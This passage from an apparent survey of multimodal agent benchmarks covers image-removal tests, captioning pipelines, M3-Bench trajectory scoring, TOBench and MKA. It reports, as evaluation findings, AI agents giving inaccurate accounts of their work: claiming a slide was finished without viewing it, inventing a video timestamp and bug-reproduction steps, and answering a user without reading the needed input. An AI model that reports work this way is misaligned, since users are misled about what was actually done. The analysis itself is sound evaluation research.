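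The wording of the control also affects the result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks without their images. On all three, the model scored higher when they didn't mention the missing image than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A benchmark maker who uses only the guessing prompt may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer from the text.

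### How often vision benchmarks fail the image-removal test

Many vision benchmarks contain a lot of questions that models can answer without the image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. Five models answered each question eight times without the image. The team then removed 40.7% of the questions because average accuracy on them was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. Average accuracy without the image was 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge.

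Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks. They also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had only the text, so it must have learned patterns in how people or software wrote the questions.

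The team's most striking figures may partly reflect lucky guesses. The team removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 74–77% of three benchmarks. On five-option questions, three models guessing randomly and independently would eliminate 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The same problem affects a result in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), where at least one of five models answered 46.1% of 4,751 questions correctly without the image. That paper cautions that such counts mean little for yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

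A better measure is how much accuracy the image adds. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found gains from 1.2 percentage points on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 points on DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents. The gain also depends on the model. Asadi and colleagues' counts for MedXpertQA-MM imply gains of about 22 points for GPT-5.1 and 40 points for Gemini 3 Pro. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy on 960 questions was 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it, so some models gained far more from the image than others.

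Other benchmarks pass the test. The strongest results come from two 2026 papers:

- A text-only model scored 23.8% on the four-option questions in *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), where random guessing would score 25%.
- Removing the image lowered accuracy on the base questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) by 34–61 points.

Questions that a model can answer without the image don't necessarily make a ranking wrong. After Yuan and colleagues removed these questions, along with ones that were too easy or faulty, the ranking of 27 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). Asadi and colleagues saw rankings change on two of three benchmarks, but they compared only three models, which had fairly similar scores. The bigger problem is that a model that scores 80% on a benchmark may read images much less reliably than its score suggests.

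Most of this evidence comes from questions that models answer directly, without tools. Search tools could make the problem worse by giving the agent more ways to answer without the image. *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a question whose written clues narrow down the possible answers until an agent can find the right one by text search alone. *VistaHop* (2026), a visual-search benchmark, checks for this during task creation by running a text-only solver on every question and flagging any it gets right. A separate test checks whether each visual clue is necessary.

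### When a caption is enough

Even if a task depends on its image, a text-only model may be able to plan the tool calls from a caption. Developers can then use the strongest text model available, replace the captioner or the planner separately, and inspect the caption that passes between them. In Salesforce's audio tests, systems that transcribed speech first did better at tool calls than models that took in the sound directly. But speech is already made of words, so a transcript usually preserves more of what matters than a caption does.

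Zeng and colleagues tested the design on five visual-search benchmarks. They gave agents either the original image or a caption written by Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision model. Tongyi DeepResearch is a text-only research model, so it received only captions. Every agent in the table below could search the web by text, and the table shows the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, caption | Qwen3-VL-30B, image | Qwen3-VL-30B, caption | Tongyi DeepResearch, caption |
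|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 67.3 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| LiveVQA | 72.7 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 60.7 |
| FVQA | 69.3 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 49.9 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| MMSearch | 57.3 | 33.3 | 40.9 | 38.0 | 45.0 |

Gemini scored between 6 and 26 points lower with captions than with images. The smaller Qwen model lost much less, and it did slightly better with captions on two benchmarks, perhaps because the much larger captioner described details that Qwen would have missed. The text-only Tongyi model, working from captions, beat Qwen with the image on four of the five benchmarks, so a good captioner and a strong text-only agent can outperform a weaker model that sees the image.

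When Zeng and colleagues also let the Qwen model search the web with the whole image, it beat Tongyi on all five. This result only partly supports direct vision, because a harness could let a text-only agent submit the image file to the same search tool.

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) improves on the fixed caption. A small vision model (3 billion parameters) writes a description tailored to the question, and a text-only model (8 billion) can send it back for more detail. In one example, the question is which animal appears on a poster. The first description mentions only a church building, so the vision model finds the right part of the image, examines it and reports a dove. The pair scored 60.8% on MMMU, against 51.6% for a single vision model with 32 billion parameters. On MIA-Bench, which tests detailed instructions about images, the pair scored lower, at 84.1% against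 89.6%.

The MMMU result is weaker support for captions than it seems, because Yuan and colleagues found that models could answer about half of MMMU's questions without the image. A better text model will score higher on those questions regardless of how good the captions are. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a text-only model scored over 75% on a set of reasoning problems using captions from strong vision models. That shows the captions were useful, but the model may have been able to answer some of these problems without them too.

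*CaptionQA* (2025), however, chose questions about details that people need in practice, and even strong proprietary models scored 9.2–16.4% lower when they answered from a caption instead of the image. Losses of this size matter more when a task has several parts. If a caption reduced the chance of identifying each product on the shelf from 90% to 80%, the chance of getting all five right would fall from 59% to 33%. On OWLViz, a test by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, the best model that saw the image directly scored only 27%, and agents that called vision models as tools did worse. But the agents often failed to use their tools effectively, so the loss of visual detail may not be the main cause of their lower scores.

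*Gym-V* (2026) trained agents in puzzles and simple games, and they learned better from images with captions than from images alone. On one path-finding task, the image-only agent made little progress, while the agent with captions quickly approached the best possible score.

A fair comparison of the two designs would use the same vision model, planning model, tools and budget. Zeng and colleagues' Gemini results don't meet this standard, because Gemini read the images itself but a different model wrote the captions. The planning model would need to accept images, so that researchers could run it with the image, with a caption written before the question, with a caption written after it, and with a captioner that it could question again. The tasks should be ones that models fail without the image, and many should come in pairs that differ by one visual detail, such as pack size.

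If the captioner that answers follow-up questions matched direct vision on these pairs at a similar cost, there would be little reason to require one model that reads both. If direct vision kept its lead, especially on positions or shapes that are hard to describe, that would be good evidence for direct vision. The test would need to be fairly large. With 250 tasks, the size of MFCL Vision, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of a few points between the designs could easily be due to chance unless researchers compared them task by task.

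## How can a test score a chain of tool calls that starts from an image?

An agent that prices five products from a photograph might make a dozen tool calls. If its final table is wrong, you can't tell from the table alone whether the agent misread a packet, chose an unsuitable tool or lost a price. Comparing the agent's calls with a reference trajectory can often locate the mistake. *M3-Bench* (2025), by Yang Zhou and colleagues, develops this comparison in detail for agents that start from an image.

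### The tasks in M3-Bench

M3-Bench has 28 types of task and 211 reference trajectories, which contain 1,337 tool calls in 644 steps, or about six calls in three steps per trajectory. One version of Zhou and colleagues' paper gives 231 tools on 28 MCP servers, while *TOBench* (2026) lists the benchmark with 232 tools in 27 domains.

In Items Price, a task type much like the shelf example, the agent identifies every product in a photo, searches Amazon for current prices and puts them in a table. In other tasks it looks up a book from its barcode, plans a fishing trip from a photo of a fish, or marks the hazards on a building site and makes slides about them.

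Zhou and colleagues call their workflows multi-hop, because some calls need the results of earlier ones, and multi-threaded, because the agent can make several independent calls in the same step. For example, one request includes a picture of an elephant, a horse and two dogs, and asks for a separate cutout of each animal. The agent first runs a detector to locate every animal. It then makes four crop calls together, since each crop needs the detector's results but not the other crops.

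A longer chain starts from a QR code. A scanner decodes it into a web address, and another tool downloads the photograph on that page. The agent recognises the Natural History Museum in London, a mapping tool supplies the coordinates, and an air-quality tool returns the current index. The agent identifies the museum without calling a tool, so its answer appears only in the address it passes to the mapping tool. A scorer that checks tool names but ignores arguments would miss a misidentified museum.

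### How the reference trajectories were made

Two models and a human check produced the references. An executor model attempts the task with the real tools. At each step it chooses tools, writes the calls and decides whether the task is complete. A judge model then reads the history and passes or fails the run. Its instructions are to fail a run if the calls come in the wrong causal order, or if a tool returns clearly wrong information and the executor continues with made-up information.

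When a run passes, a model removes failed and unnecessary calls from it and merges calls into one step if the executor could have made them in parallel. People then verify the resulting trajectory.

To test whether this tidying helps, Zhou and colleagues showed 30 researchers pairs of trajectories, one straight from a model and one that people had optimised. The researchers preferred the optimised trajectory in 589 of 600 comparisons. This is good evidence that the tidying helps, but it doesn't show that the reference is the only good route, because the researchers never compared it with a different good one.

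### How the scorer matches calls

The scorer has to decide which of the agent's calls correspond to which reference calls. It does this in five steps:

1. It turns each call into a line of text containing the tool's name and arguments.
2. A sentence encoder converts each line into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. Identical texts score 1.
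3. The scorer compares only calls to the same tool.
4. It discards pairs whose similarity is too low.
5. From the remaining pairs, it picks the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm.

Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.6 and treat pairs above 0.8 as high-confidence matches. They chose the values that agreed best with people's ratings of 40 pairs of calls, a small sample for a threshold that affects every score.

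The matching is one-to-one so that an agent can't earn credit twice for the same reference call. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best overall matching, matters when several calls look alike. Suppose an agent's first search has a similarity of 0.90 to reference search A and 0.80 to reference search B, and its second has 0.85 to A and 0.55 to B. A greedy scorer, which takes the best pair first, would match the first search to A and leave the second with B, below the cut-off. The best overall matching pairs the first search with B and the second with A, so both count. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, also uses optimal matching so that a greedy choice never rejects a correct run.

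### A worked example

Suppose the reference trajectory has two product searches in its first step and a call that creates a table in its second. The agent makes three searches, each in a separate step, and never creates the table. The similarities are:

| | Agent's search 1 | Agent's search 2 | Agent's search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference search A | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Reference search B | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

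With an illustrative cut-off of 0.5, every pair is eligible. The best matching assigns A to the agent's search 1 and B to its search 2, for a total of 1.80. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 would give the same matching.

Let |M| be the number of matched pairs. Then:

- recall = |M| / (number of reference calls) = 2/3
- precision = |M| / (number of the agent's calls) = 2/3

Recall falls because the table is missing, and precision falls because of the extra search.

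Three further measures look at how the agent arranged its calls. Step coherence checks whether calls that belong together in the reference stayed together. If the matched calls from reference step *ℓ* are spread over *k*ₗ of the agent's steps, that step scores 1/*k*ₗ. The trajectory's score is the average over reference steps, weighted by the number of matched calls *w*ₗ in each:

step coherence = Σ *w*ₗ(1/*k*ₗ) / Σ *w*ₗ

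The agent spread searches A and B over two steps, so the coherence of the first reference step is 1/2.

Merge purity checks for the opposite fault, where the agent puts calls from different reference steps into one step. For each agent step *b*, let *P*(*b*) be its share of the total matched similarity, and let *q*(*a*|*b*) be the share of step *b*'s similarity that comes from reference step *a*. With *G* reference steps represented among the matches:

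merge purity = 1 − *H* / log *G*, where *H* = −Σ *P*(*b*) Σ *q*(*a*|*b*) log *q*(*a*|*b*)

*H*, the average entropy, measures how mixed the agent's steps are. It is zero if every agent step contains matches from only one reference step.

Order consistency looks at pairs of matched calls that fall in different steps in both trajectories:

order consistency = 1 − (pairs in reversed order) / (all such pairs)

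The first agent has no score on merge purity or order consistency, because both its matches come from one reference step. Suppose a second agent makes search A and creates the table in its first step, before any prices have arrived, then makes search B in its second step. All three calls match with a similarity of 0.9, so recall and precision are both 1, even though the table has no prices in it. The first step mixes two reference steps equally and accounts for two-thirds of the total similarity, which gives a merge purity of 1/3. Step coherence is (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1)/3, or 2/3. The only comparable pair is search B and the table, which are in the wrong order, so order consistency is 0.

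A weak agent could still do well on these three measures by matching only one easy call. Zhou and colleagues therefore weight each trajectory's score by its recall. The reported figure is Σ *NrF* / Σ *N*, where *N* is the number of reference calls in a trajectory, *r* is its recall and *F* is its score. This lowers the first agent's coherence from 1/2 to 1/3.

When all of a task's reference calls belong to one step, no pairs of calls are comparable, so the formula for order consistency divides zero by zero. The published results suggest that the scorer then records a 0. All 14 models have an order consistency of zero on Items Price and on Attraction, even though one of them matched 78% of the reference calls on Attraction. Merge purity is also undefined for these tasks, but the scorer seems to give it full marks, since the reported value is about equal to recall. If this is right, even a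 perfect agent couldn't average more than 7/8 on these tasks.

### Results for 2025 models

The overall score averages eight measures: recall, precision, argument similarity, the three structural measures and two grades from model judges. GPT-5 scored highest at 0.482, with a recall of 0.627. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.423 and Grok 4 scored 0.411.

GPT-5 averaged 14.8 calls per task, more than twice as many as the references contain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.0 and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 2.7. Claude 4.5 Haiku's precision was high, at 0.480, but with so few calls it could match at most 43% of the reference calls, even if every call were right.

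Scores also varied widely between tasks. GPT-5 scored 0.851 on cutting out animals but 0.252 on Vision Research, where the agent identifies animals and finds papers about them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which did poorly overall, was the best model on Vision Research at 0.474. On Items Price, the shelf task, Grok 4 did best at 0.492, and Claude 4.5 Haiku matched none of the reference calls. Each task type had only seven or eight trajectories on average, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

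Zhou and colleagues also replayed each model's calls through the MCP software and sorted them into five outcomes:

- The call's format was illegal. In one case GLM-4.5V wrapped its call in markers that weren't valid JSON.
- The tool didn't exist. Qwen2.5-VL-72B kept calling `ocr/perform` in a task where the right name was `ocr/perform_ocr`. It never read the film title with a tool, but still told the user that the film wasn't showing near New York.
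- The arguments were invalid.
- The call was valid, but the server couldn't find the requested resource.
- The call succeeded.

A larger share of the stronger models' calls succeeded. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.5V, the team attributes much of the shortfall to invented tools and ignored instructions rather than weak multi-step reasoning. Better tool descriptions might help these models a lot.

However, a call can succeed and still be the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to compare the air quality at two landmarks and mistook a building in Tokyo for one in Xining, in western China. The mapping tool returned coordinates in Xining. The model then called air-quality tools that didn't exist and relied instead on what it called historical patterns. Replaying the calls would catch the invented tools but not the misidentified building.

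The published M3-Bench scores cover only models from 2025 and are probably well out of date. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5 led at launch with 44.5%, according to Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*. That is about half the current top score on the revised test. Current models would probably do much better on M3-Bench too, but their scores might rise less than on MCP-Atlas because a better agent doesn't necessarily follow the reference more closely.

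### Are wrong arguments really the main problem?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have a persistent gap in "argument fidelity". GPT-5's argument similarity was 0.583, but this figure seems to include calls that the scorer couldn't match at all, so it may understate how accurate the arguments were in the calls it did match.

In the worked example, the two matched searches have an average similarity of 0.90. If the scorer instead divides their sum by the number of reference calls, the result is (0.92 + 0.88)/3, or 0.60. This counts the missing table call as having an argument similarity of zero, although the agent never wrote any arguments for it.

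The paper's per-task results fit this formula. On every task type except a diagnostic for the NixOS operating system, no model's argument similarity exceeds its recall. Argument similarity divided by recall is always at least about 0.63, as expected if the scorer discards pairs below 0.6.

On this reading, GPT-5's matched calls had an average similarity of about 0.583/0.627, or 0.93. Its "argument" score fell 0.417 short of perfect. Nearly nine-tenths of that gap (0.373) came from low recall, meaning reference calls that went unmatched, and only 0.044 came from differences within matched calls.

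This doesn't completely rule out argument errors. A reference call can go unmatched because the agent never made it, because the agent used another tool, or because the agent's arguments were so different from the reference that the pair's similarity fell below the cut-off. Only the last is an argument error. A more useful report would give the average similarity of the matched calls and count the three kinds of unmatched call separately.

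### How far to trust the averages

For a single task type, the average is the unweighted mean of the eight measures. On the task of identifying a film and finding where it is showing, GPT-5 scores 0.889, 0.519, 0.849, 0.833, 0.667, 0.249, 0.640 and 0.603, which average to the reported 0.656.

The overall scores don't follow this rule. The plain mean of GPT-5's eight overall figures is 0.506, not 0.482. Weighting some tasks more than others can't explain the difference by itself, because the mean of the columns would still equal the average if every column and the average used the same weights. The columns may use different weights, or the numbers may come from different runs.

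The weights also affect the ranking. If every task type except the NixOS one counts equally, GPT-5 averages about 0.53, Grok 4 about 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.46. GPT-5 stays first, but Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places.

The per-task results have two other oddities. Grok 4 has judge grades of exactly 0.606 and 0.530 on 23 task types, from planning a fishing trip to looking up a barcode. Other models' grades repeat in a similar way, so most of the per-task results evidently contain a grade pooled across tasks. For 12 of the 14 models, the results for a museum task are also identical in every column to those for a task about research stations and solar flares, so one set is probably a copy of the other. These oddities don't affect the matching method, but they are a reason to ignore small differences between models.

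### What text similarity misses

Scoring requires knowing whether one call could do the other's job, but a sentence encoder measures only how similar the two calls are as text.

For example, "Harrow Mill rolled oats 500 g" and "Harrow Mill rolled oats 900 g" differ by one character. Their similarity is probably well above 0.8, yet the second search returns prices for the wrong packet. The rest of the call can raise the similarity further. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is an Amazon search for a "Pepsi 20 oz bottle", which also specifies the website and the number of results. An agent that misread the bottle's size would still get both of those right.

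The problem is probably worse for positions in an image. In the cutout task, the reference crops the elephant from pixel (473, 153) to (1079, 952) and the horse from (1105, 364) to (1428, 1015). These boxes don't overlap, so a score based on their shared area would be 0. As text, however, the two crop calls share the tool, argument names and input file, and differ only in four numbers and the output filename. Sentence encoders aren't designed to compare coordinates.

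A correct search can also score too low. A search for "half-kilo bag of Harrow Mill porridge oats" might find the right product but score lower than the search for 900 g.

Stricter rules avoid some of these errors. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) compares the tool's name and parameters with the solution. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to reason with a calculator, requires matching calls to agree on quantities, operation and position in the trajectory. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs each reference call with the agent's call of the same name that shares the most parameters. A conversation passes only if the agent reproduces every reference call, parameter and tool output exactly.

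Rules like these would catch the 900 g packet, but exact comparison would also fail an agent for writing "500g" without the space. A better scorer could check each argument according to its type, requiring exact agreement on product codes, converting sizes to a common unit, measuring the overlap of image regions and using the sentence encoder only for free text. This takes more work because someone has to label the arguments of all 232 tools by type.

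### When a good route goes unmatched

The scorer compares only calls to the same tool, so an agent that looks up both prices on a retailer's own server instead of Amazon's gets no credit for those calls. If it then creates the table correctly, its recall and precision are both 1/3, even when every price is right.

In the landmark task, for example, the description specifies a geocoding tool for finding coordinates, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a place search. For the landmark in Beijing that it identified correctly, the search returned the coordinates it needed. If the reference uses the geocoding tool, this valid call gets no credit.

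*DynSTEER* (2026) raises the same objection to single-path matching in general. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents, gives smaller examples: independent read-only calls can come in different orders, and a parameter such as the maximum number of results can reasonably vary.

Some references also depend on choices the agent can't know about. In one fishing task, the user asks for a route "from the usual starting point", and the reference starts in Newark, New Jersey, which the photo of an eel doesn't show. In a slide-making task, the reference includes the titles of popular Reddit posts, which will have changed by the time another agent runs the task.

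The penalty for extra calls may be particularly unfair to agents that work with images. An agent might sensibly crop a blurry label to check it, or repeat a search after noticing a misreading. Both can lower precision if the reference goes straight to the right product, and the tidying process removes failed and unnecessary calls from the references. The prompts warn agents that extra calls may reduce their score, so the test partly measures how well they follow that warning.

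Step coherence has a similar weakness. *AuditKIT* points out that making independent calls one after another can be functionally correct. The first agent in the worked example lost half its coherence score for running its two searches this way, although a user would get the same prices only a little later.

One remedy is to accept several reference trajectories. *AuditKIT* lets a test's makers list alternatives and scores the agent against the one that fits best. It warns that this score is optimistic, because the scorer chooses the trajectory after seeing what the agent did. The makers also have to think of the alternatives in advance, which is hard with more than 200 tools.

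Other tests give the reference less authority:

- *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports exact trajectory matches alongside a looser measure of whether the agent called the required tools in the right order. It also checks the final answer, and uses a model judge when there is no reference.
- *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) shows its model judge the reference but tells it to accept other tools and orders that complete the task.
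- *EnvFactory* combines a trajectory score with a check of the final database and subtracts a penalty for length: *R* = *α R*(trajectory) + (1 − *α*)*R*(state) − *γP*(length). With *α* = 0.5, an agent that scored 1/3 on its trajectory but left the database exactly right would get 0.67 before the penalty.

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

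### Why not leave it to a model judge?

A model judge can recognise a good sequence of tool calls even if it isn't in a reference answer. *ATP-Bench* (2026) relies entirely on model judges for scoring. One judge checks whether each tool call was necessary, correct and in the right place, another looks for necessary calls that the agent missed, and a third combines their reports into a score from 0 to 100. This method needs no reference answer and doesn't require running every tool.

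Zhou and colleagues rely less on judges, treating their grades as auxiliary, and emphasise that their own matching is auditable. If an agent loses marks for a missing search, anyone can look up which calls the scorer compared and how similar they were. Rerunning the scorer gives the same result, whereas a judge model's grade may change between runs or after an update.

The team also limits the effect of any one erratic judge by having four models grade each run, dropping the highest and lowest grades, and averaging the other two. Grades of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 would give 0.55. This doesn't help if most of the judges share a bias. In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues address a different source of instability by shuffling the judge's prompt and averaging the resulting scores.

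The more serious limitation is that the judges are instructed to rely only on the agent's visible output and not to use any correct answer. They grade task completion by awarding up to 3 points for planning, 3 for the process and 4 for the result. An agent that misread 500 g as 900 g, searched efficiently and produced a neat table of real prices could therefore get almost full marks. The judges would need the photograph, or a verified description of it, to spot the error.

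The judges' other grade, for information grounding, does use the reference. The judges measure how many key steps the agent covered, accepting paraphrases and ignoring extra steps. This grade is less strict than the Hungarian matching, but it still depends on the route chosen for the reference.

The two approaches can rank models quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher overall score than Grok 4, but its pooled grade for task completion was only eighth of the 14 models, at 0.487 against Grok 4's 0.606. Maybe Gemini followed the references closely without finishing as many tasks, or maybe the judges preferred the way other models presented their work. Human grades of the final answers would help decide between these explanations.

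References are more useful for showing roughly where a run went wrong than for deciding whether it succeeded. To decide that, a test can grade the answer, as Bandi and colleagues do, or check the final state of the environment, which Anthropic calls the outcome. If the task produces a slide deck or marked-up image, the test needs to check the file itself, because a correct sequence of calls can still produce an unreadable slide.

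Even a perfect match between trajectories wouldn't separate a misreading of the image from the later errors it causes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistakenly placed a Tokyo building in Xining, any later call that used that location was bound to be wrong too. A test could measure the effect of the misreading by rerunning the agent from the same point with the correct landmark filled in, much as GTA's step-by-step mode gives a model the correct earlier steps. A rise in score from 0.40 to 0.75 would mean that most of the original loss came from perception, while a rise to only 0.45 would mean that the agent needed better planning or tool use more than better perception.

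## How can a test check the documents and images that an agent produces?

Like the marked-up floor plan, a hotel's welcome slide has no single correct version for a scorer to compare it with. Some faults, such as overlapping text, may be obvious only once software has rendered the slide as an image.

The agent has a similar problem. It builds a slide through calls such as "add a text box half an inch from the top", and every call can succeed even if the boxes overlap. So the agent has to render the slide (turn the file into an image), look at it and fix what is wrong. TOBench, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether agents do this.

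### A slide the agent never looked at

In one TOBench task, a resort manager wants a slide for the TV in a guest's room. The guest, Leo, is turning ten and loves space. The agent gets a photo of Leo, a slide template and the hotel's logo. It has to turn the photo into a picture of Leo as an astronaut, place it in the template, add a title in 32-point type and a greeting in 24-point type, and put the logo at the bottom. The instructions also include checking the finished layout and adjusting it if necessary.

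In the run that *TOBench* reproduces, the agent looked at the astronaut picture and accepted it. It then added the title, greeting, picture and logo in four successful calls. To check the slide, it extracted the text, listed the shapes and confirmed that the file existed, but it never rendered the slide. It then reported that the task was complete.

The log shows what probably went wrong. The agent added a new text box for the title instead of filling in the template's placeholder, which still contained the words "Welcome Title". The new box starts 0.5 inches from the top of the slide and the placeholder starts at 0.73 inches, so the two titles probably overlap. The agent also put the top edge of the logo 7.5 inches down, which is the full height of a standard slide, so the logo may not be visible.

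A script that checked the file for the right words, font sizes and logo would pass this slide, but anyone who looked at it would notice the overlap.

### How TOBench builds and checks its tasks

TOBench has 67 customer-service tasks and 33 creation tasks, such as making advertisements or game assets. The tasks use 27 MCP servers with 324 tools, including 54 for Word documents and 37 for PowerPoint. Some tasks also involve audio or video. For each task, the agent gets only the relevant servers and up to 100 turns. The team wrote one of the servers so that agents could export slides, spreadsheets and documents as images and inspect their own work.

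A language model proposed about 200 scenarios and 600 candidate tasks. Two doctoral students spent about a month collecting real cases and files to go with them, and discarded roughly two-thirds of what they found. The benchmark ended up with 100 tasks because some tools weren't reliable enough to support the rest.

Each task has its own checker. A model drafts a list of points to check and a script that checks them, and people review both. The points are of three kinds. For the astronaut slide, they could look like this:

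| Kind of check | How it works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Code reads the file | The title is in 32-point type |
| Visual or semantic | A vision model looks at the rendered slide | The layout follows the template and nothing overlaps |
| Tool use | Code reads the log of tool calls | The agent called the image generator |

For tasks that depend on live facts, such as the weather, the checker may also repeat the agent's query.

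A task counts as solved only if every point passes. If *e*₁ to *e*ₘ are the results for the *m* points, each either 1 or 0, the task's score is their product:

*S* = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₘ

One failed point makes the whole product zero.

### TOBench results

People solved 94.0% of the tasks, and the best model solved 41.0%. The table shows six of the 18 models with published scores.

| Model | All tasks | Hard customer service | Hard creation | Cost per task |
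|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.0% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 13 | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.0% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 13 | $2.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.0% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 13 | $2.62 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 32.0% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 13 | $0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.0% | 2 of 10 | 1 of 13 | $0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 26.8% | 1 of 9 | 1 of 13 | $0.94 |

(GPT-5's percentages only make sense if it completed 97 tasks, so three of its runs are apparently missing.)

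With 100 tasks, each score has a margin of error of nearly ten points. Qwen3.5-Plus could plausibly solve from 31% to 51% of similar tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 23% to 41%. The nine-point gap between their scores has a margin of about 13 points if we treat the two runs as independent, so it is weak evidence that Qwen is better.

The scores on hard tasks are even less certain. No model solved more than 3 of the 23, but a model that could solve 15% of hard creation tasks would still fail all 13 about 12% of the time. The gap between the models and people is much too large to be due to chance. However, *TOBench* doesn't report who the people were or how long they had. None of the models is current, so today's best models would probably score considerably higher.

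### Why the agents failed

The team sorted the failures by hand. Weaker models often chose the wrong tool or gave it invalid arguments. Stronger models made fewer of these mistakes, and their remaining errors were mostly in perception and in checking the finished product.

Some of the perception errors were small. Gemini 3 Pro had to read a sketch of a wedding layout, leave out one cancelled table and its chairs, and make a budget in Excel. It counted 28 chairs when there were 27. At $5 a chair, the budget came to $220 instead of $215, and the task failed just as it would have if Gemini had produced no spreadsheet.

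The team describes three ways agents failed to check their work. Some never looked at what they had produced. Others checked only its file size or metadata, which the team calls pseudo-verification. A third group inspected the parts but not the finished page. The agent in the hotel task failed in the second and third ways, since it viewed the astronaut picture but relied on extracted text for the slide.

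Repeated attempts don't always help either. Qwen3.5-Plus had to place two signatures on a scanned lease, and it spent turns 5 to 40 moving and resizing them. In the final image, the landlord's signature still covered a label, and the tenant's was on the page footer. An agent can act, inspect the result and revise it, and still fail if it can't judge positions accurately.

Other faults don't show in the product. GPT-4o had to write a bug report from a recording of a Minecraft glitch, including the exact time the glitch occurred. It viewed only the first frame, then made up the time and the steps to reproduce the glitch. As with the misread packet of oats, a judge would need the correct answer or the original recording to catch this.

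### How MKA grades professional work

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, describes 200 private tasks, 20 in each of ten industries. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, and a second expert in the same job reviewed each one. Tasks come with an average of 7.3 files, such as blueprints, X-rays, maps and contracts, and 88% of tasks require the agent to produce a finished file.

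In one published example, the agent has to assess which council buildings could have solar panels. It must recognise Nottingham from an unlabelled map, combine building outlines with data on elevation and sunlight, and write a report with maps and a ranking of the top five buildings. The rubric for grading the report has 62 criteria.

The rubrics average 71 criteria across all tasks. According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, Google gives 75% of the weight to factual accuracy and 25% to visual design. If a task followed this split exactly, a report with full marks for accuracy and none for design would score 75%.

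Experts give each criterion *j* a weight *w*ⱼ from 1 to 5, and a model judge marks it as met (*s*ⱼ = 1) or not (*s*ⱼ = 0). As with VisualToolBench's partial scores, the task's score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Many criteria are easy for current models, so Singh and colleagues separate them from the harder ones. They ran four earlier models three times on each task. If all four met a criterion in at least two of three runs, they classed it as a baseline criterion. The other 7,888 of the 14,284 criteria count towards the headline score.

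This split is slightly unfair to the four models used to make it. Any criterion that one of them regularly failed is classed as harder, whereas an outside model may fail some baseline criteria, which don't affect the headline score. Two of the four, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also appear in the public results, and their headline scores are probably a little too low.

### MKA results and costs

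Singh and colleagues ran four newer models once on each task:

| Model | Harder criteria (headline) | All criteria | Baseline criteria | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% | 95.7% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | 96.4% | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | 95.8% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | 95.2% | $6.03 |

The top three are effectively tied. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on the harder criteria, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to 5.5. That interval doesn't account for the variation a model would show if it ran the same tasks again.

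Fable cost about six times as much as Carbon, mainly because it used far more tokens and took 129 turns per task, compared with Carbon's 47. Artificial Analysis, which hosts the public leaderboard, got the same headline scores after rounding but somewhat different costs: $31.97 for Fable and $6.29 for Carbon. GPT-6.1 Sol scored within ten points of Fable for $1.11 per task. For a company with thousands of routine reports to write, the lower cost could easily matter more than the difference in quality.

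The leaderboard also ranks models by industry and file type. Gemini models lead on images, for example, while no model gets above 52% on Word documents or text files. But each industry has only 20 tasks, and only nine tasks require an image, so many of these leads could be due to chance.

### Why 41% and 57% can't be compared

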